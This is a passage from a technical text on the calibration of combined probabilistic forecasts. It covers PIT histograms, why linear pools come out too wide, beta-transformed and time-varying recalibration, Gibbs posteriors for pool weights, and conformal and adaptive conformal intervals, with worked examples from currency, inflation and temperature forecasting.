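The Bayesian guarantee is an average over the prior, so it doesn't fix the coverage at any particular true weight. Take forecasters A and B again, with σ = 0.5, twelve periods, and a normal prior on A's weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. If A forecasts 2.0, the 90% predictive interval has this coverage over repeated records:

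| True weight on A | B forecasts 3.0 | B forecasts 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 60% |

Weights near 1 are rare under this prior, so average coverage is still 90%. But if A's true weight is 1, the interval will miss the outcome far too often when the forecasters disagree sharply. If the model is wrong, even average coverage may not be 90%.

### The probability integral transform

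The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred, u = F(y), where F is the forecast's distribution function. With a predictive mean of 2.40 and standard deviation of 0.526, an outcome of 3.0 has a PIT of 0.87. If F is the true distribution of a continuous outcome, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, because the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% quantile 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other quantile.

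An equal-tailed 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95. A histogram of past PITs therefore shows the coverage of every central interval at once, and its shape shows what is wrong. For normal forecasts of a normal outcome, the main cases are:

| Forecast | Histogram | Outcomes below the 90% interval | Outcomes above it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | 5% | 5% | 90% |
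| Standard deviation 25% too small | U-shaped | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Standard deviation 25% too large | Hump in the middle | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | Slopes down to the right | 13% | 2% | 86% |

Gneiting and Ranjan summarize a forecast's spread by the variance of its probability integral transform (PIT), which is 1/12, or 0.083, when the PIT is uniform. A variance below 1/12 means the forecast is too wide, and a variance above it means the forecast is too narrow. If the forecast is normal with the right centre and a standard deviation s times the true one, the PIT variance is arcsin(1/(1 + s²))/(2π), which is 0.111 for s = 0.75 and 0.064 for s = 1.25.

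A PIT histogram can be flat because errors in different periods cancel. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, simulated a pool that was too narrow in some periods and too wide in others, and its histogram over the whole sample was close to flat. The PITs of good one-step forecasts should also be independent, so a run of misses is a warning even if the total number of misses is right.

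Coverage estimates are also noisy. If the true coverage is 90% and misses are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is 6 percentage points for 24 quarters and 2 points for 222 months.

### Pools of calibrated forecasts are too wide

If a linear pool gives weight w_k to a density with mean μ_k and variance σ_k², its variance is

Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ̄)², where μ̄ = Σ w_k μ_k

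The second term is the disagreement between the forecasters, and it makes the pool wider than its average component. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that pooling well-calibrated experts can only reduce calibration. In Gneiting and Ranjan's proof, the pool's distribution function is the weighted average of the forecasters', so its PIT is the weighted average of their PITs. Each forecaster's PIT has variance 1/12, and an average of variables with equal variances has a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated. The pool's PITs therefore cluster towards the middle.

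Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal quantities and noise whose variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each of three forecasters sees a different one of the three quantities, knows the noise variance, and issues the correct distribution given that information. Their forecast variances average 3.5, which is also their expected squared error. Disagreement adds 2/3 to the variance of the equally weighted pool, bringing it to 4.17. Averaging also cancels some of the forecasters' errors, which lowers the expected squared error of the pool's mean by 2/3, to 2.83. The pool's variance therefore exceeds its expected squared error by twice the disagreement. By a normal approximation, the pool's 90% interval contains the outcome about 95% of the time.

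Averaging the forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities gives a variance of 3.5 in this example. The interval is narrower but still too wide, and it contains the outcome 93% of the time.

The extra width helps when the forecasters are overconfident. Hora found that an equally weighted pool of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the individual experts. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the pool grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that.

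The extra width also matters little if the forecasters nearly agree. Krüger pooled a survey forecast of two American inflation measures with the forecast of a Bayesian vector autoregression. In current-quarter forecasts, disagreement accounted for only 7% of the pool's expected score on average, and there was no evidence of miscalibration in a test. But disagreement accounted for about half of the expected score in late 2008 and the spring of 2020.

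### Regressions can be too narrow or too wide

A regression on point forecasts does not add the disagreement among forecasts to the variance in this way, so its coverage depends mostly on how well its error distribution and weights fit the period being forecast.

The size of forecast errors may change over time. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 in three quarters of periods and 1.0 in the rest, but the model assumes one constant variance. With a long record, the estimated σ is about 0.61. The 90% intervals then contain 99% of outcomes in calm periods and 68% in volatile ones. Overall coverage is 91%, so someone who checks only that figure will miss the problem.

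If heavy-tailed errors follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the model uses a normal distribution with the same variance, the 90% interval is slightly too wide and contains 92% of outcomes. The 99% interval is too narrow and misses 2.2% of outcomes instead of 1%.

Finally, the best weights may change over time. In the earlier example, the best weight on A drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but a model with constant weights still gives A an average weight of 0.74 twelve periods later. If the two forecasts differ by 1 and σ is 0.5, that model's 90% interval contains the next outcome 72% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.90 for the weights, coverage is 91%, partly because the interval is 18% wider.

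A badly scaled prior can cause an even larger error, as in the revenue model, where the prior made the intervals many times too wide.

### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proposed correcting a linear pool of probabilities for yes-or-no events after forming it. Gneiting and Ranjan extended the method to numerical outcomes:

G(y) = B( Σ w_k F_k(y) )

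Here B is the distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two weights. With α = β = 1, the corrected forecast is the same as the pool. With α = β = 1.5, the corrected forecast's 5% and 95% points are the pool's 9.7% and 90.3% points. If the pool is roughly normal, this makes the 90% interval about a fifth narrower. Unequal parameters also shift the forecast. The forecaster chooses α, β and the weights together to get the best log score on past data.

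The method assumes that one correction suits every period. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for any set of continuous forecasts that together cover the possible outcomes, some α and β give a PIT variance of 1/12. But a PIT can have the right variance without being uniform, so *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) overstates this result by concluding that the corrected pool will be calibrated.

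Gneiting and Ranjan tested it on simulated data, with three calibrated forecasters, and on two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport from eight runs of a weather model. Both tests used 500 cases to fit the pools. They report PIT variances, which the arcsine formula converts into the approximate coverage of a 90% interval:

| Forecast | Simulation: PIT variance | Implied coverage | Log score | Temperature: PIT variance | Implied coverage | Log score |
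|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.081 to 0.086 | 89% to 91% | 1.99 to 2.02 | 0.067 to 0.074 | 93% to 95% | 2.04 to 2.17 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 95% | 1.92 | 0.057 | 97% | 2.01 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 90% | 1.89 | 0.072 | 94% | 1.96 |

The correction worked almost perfectly in the simulation. The individual temperature forecasts were already too wide in the test period, and a correction fitted to earlier data could not remove the excess width. For daily S&P 500 returns, the correction barely changed the log score.

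This method adds two parameters to the plain linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan advise that the plain pool may be the better choice when past data are scarce.

### Recalibration that changes over time

Wu and Griffin apply the same idea to any combined forecast and let the correction change. They leave the weights alone and pass the combined distribution function through an increasing curve, either the beta function or a more flexible spline. After each outcome:

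1. Compute the PIT of the uncorrected forecast.
2. Work out which change in the curve's parameters would have raised the density at that PIT.
3. Move the parameters a small step in that direction.

When α = β = 1, a PIT of 0.5 raises both parameters, which narrows the next interval. A PIT of 0.99 raises α and lowers β, which moves probability towards the upper tail. Five versions with different step sizes run in parallel, and the ones with better recent scores get more weight. An optional neural network also adjusts the curve according to the shape of the current forecast, so the curve can change before any misses occur.

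Wu and Griffin show that the largest possible average gain in log score from recalibration equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PITs from a uniform distribution, which is zero for a calibrated forecast. In simulations where the miscalibration was constant, a fixed recalibration curve scored about 0.02 per period higher than the time-varying ones. When the forecasts switched between too narrow and too wide, the time-varying curves scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher. The corrections can also make successive PITs depend on one another.

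They then forecast monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar with 32 models. They combined these once with a linear pool whose weights favour good recent forecasts, and once with dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS), the regression on hidden states with moving weights. Before recalibration, the 90% intervals performed as follows:

| Currency | Linear pool: coverage | BPS: coverage | Extra width of BPS interval |
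|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 91.4% | 92.3% | 9% |
| Canadian dollar | 88.3% | 92.3% | 12% |
| Euro | 91.9% | 93.7% | 14% |
| Japanese yen | 93.2% | 95.0% | 5% |
| New Zealand dollar | 91.4% | 93.7% | 9% |
| Norwegian krone | 87.4% | 91.9% | 12% |
| Swedish krona | 91.4% | 94.1% | 16% |
| Swiss franc | 92.8% | 96.4% | 13% |
| British pound | 92.8% | 95.9% | 15% |

The shares are consistent with a test period of 222 months, so a single currency's figure could easily be off by 2 percentage points or more. But the BPS intervals contain the outcome more than 90% of the time for all nine currencies, averaging 94% against 91% for the pool. The pool is probably close to calibrated because its 32 models are vector autoregressions that differ only in how strongly they shrink their coefficients, which leaves little room for their forecasts to differ.

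The BPS intervals for the pound narrowed slowly over the sample and barely reacted to the turbulence of 2008 and 2009. The estimate of the error variance used a discount factor of 0.99, so it averaged roughly the last 100 months. A lower factor might have fixed part of the problem without recalibration.

Recalibration helped BPS most where BPS was worst calibrated. For the euro, the franc and the yen, the time-varying beta curves improved the log score by 0.04 to 0.05 per month, or 4% to 5% more density on the outcomes. The interval score for the yen improved by about 7%. No correction improved the linear pool's log score significantly, and several made it significantly worse.

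The results were different for US inflation, where Wu and Griffin used the same four models as McAlinn and West's original test of BPS. The linear pool forecast inflation too high, and its PITs failed three of the four uniformity tests. After each of the corrections, the PITs passed all four. The time-varying beta curve improved the 95% interval score by 9%. A fixed spline, which had 13 parameters fitted to at most 150 PITs, made the log score worse. On the shorter period that included BPS, the BPS forecasts already had the better log score, and almost every correction worsened it. Wu and Griffin report interval scores after recalibration but not coverage, so it is unclear how close the corrected intervals came to 90% coverage.

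### Posteriors built from a scoring rule

Recalibration leaves the weights unchanged. A Gibbs posterior changes how the data determine them, by replacing the likelihood with a score. It has no connection with the Gibbs sampler beyond the name. For pool weights ω it is

p(ω | D) ∝ exp(−η · n · S(ω)) · p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the prior, S(ω) is the pool's average score over n past periods, and η is a positive number called the learning rate. With the log score and η = 1, this is the ordinary posterior for the weights of a linear pool. Wadsworth and Niemi's *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior* instead uses the CRPS, which is less sensitive to a single extreme outcome. For forecasts over time, the paper multiplies a period's influence by 0.98 for each period that has passed, so that influence halves in about 34 periods.

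The method assumes only that the score measures what matters, so the pool need not be the true distribution. However, the forecaster has to choose η. Suppose two sets of weights have average CRPS values of 0.30 and 0.32 over 50 periods. The data favour the first set by a factor of 2.7 with η = 1 and by a factor of 148 with η = 5. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so switching from percentages to fractions changes the posterior unless η changes too. Wadsworth and Niemi mention two common ways to set η. One is cross-validation, and the other is to tune η until credible intervals for the weights, rather than forecast intervals for the outcomes, have the right coverage over repeated samples.

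Wadsworth and Niemi found that the method outperformed equal weights and model averaging, both in simulations and on forecasts from the 2023–24 FluSight competition, in which teams predict US hospital admissions for influenza. However, a linear pool is still too wide even with better weights. In Krüger's example with three equally good forecasters, equal weights have the best expected CRPS of any fixed weights, but they also make the pool as underconfident as possible.

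### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction is a frequentist method that sets the width of an interval directly from past misses. It can adjust the intervals of any combination, including a Bayesian one:

1. Estimate the weights on one part of the record and keep them fixed.
2. For each of the n remaining periods, divide the absolute forecast error by the predictive standard deviation.
3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
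4. Extend the next interval by that ratio times the new predictive standard deviation on each side.

If the n old ratios and the new one are exchangeable, the new ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 0.9. This holds even if the model and the prior are wrong. With twelve periods, the rule uses the largest ratio, and the coverage is 12/13, or 92%, if there are no ties. A 90% interval needs at least nine periods and a 95% interval at least 19, and these periods can't also be used to estimate the weights.

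The conformal guarantee, like the Bayesian one, holds only on average. In the example with calm and volatile periods, a conformal interval based on a constant σ would have 90% coverage overall but would contain only about two thirds of the outcomes in volatile periods. If the errors become permanently larger, they are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for such changes. As Wu and Griffin describe it, the method adjusts the stated level of each interval according to whether the previous one contained the outcome. For a long-run miss rate of 10%, the update is

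a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(0.10 − miss_t)

where a_t is the miss rate that the next interval aims for, miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.5%. One miss therefore cancels nine hits. If a falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so a can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates then shows that the observed miss rate over T periods is within 19/T of 10%, whatever the outcomes do. That is a tight bound for 1,000 days (1.9 percentage points) but a useless one for 40 quarters. The method also corrects only the interval, so a forecaster who needs the whole distribution still has to recalibrate that separately.
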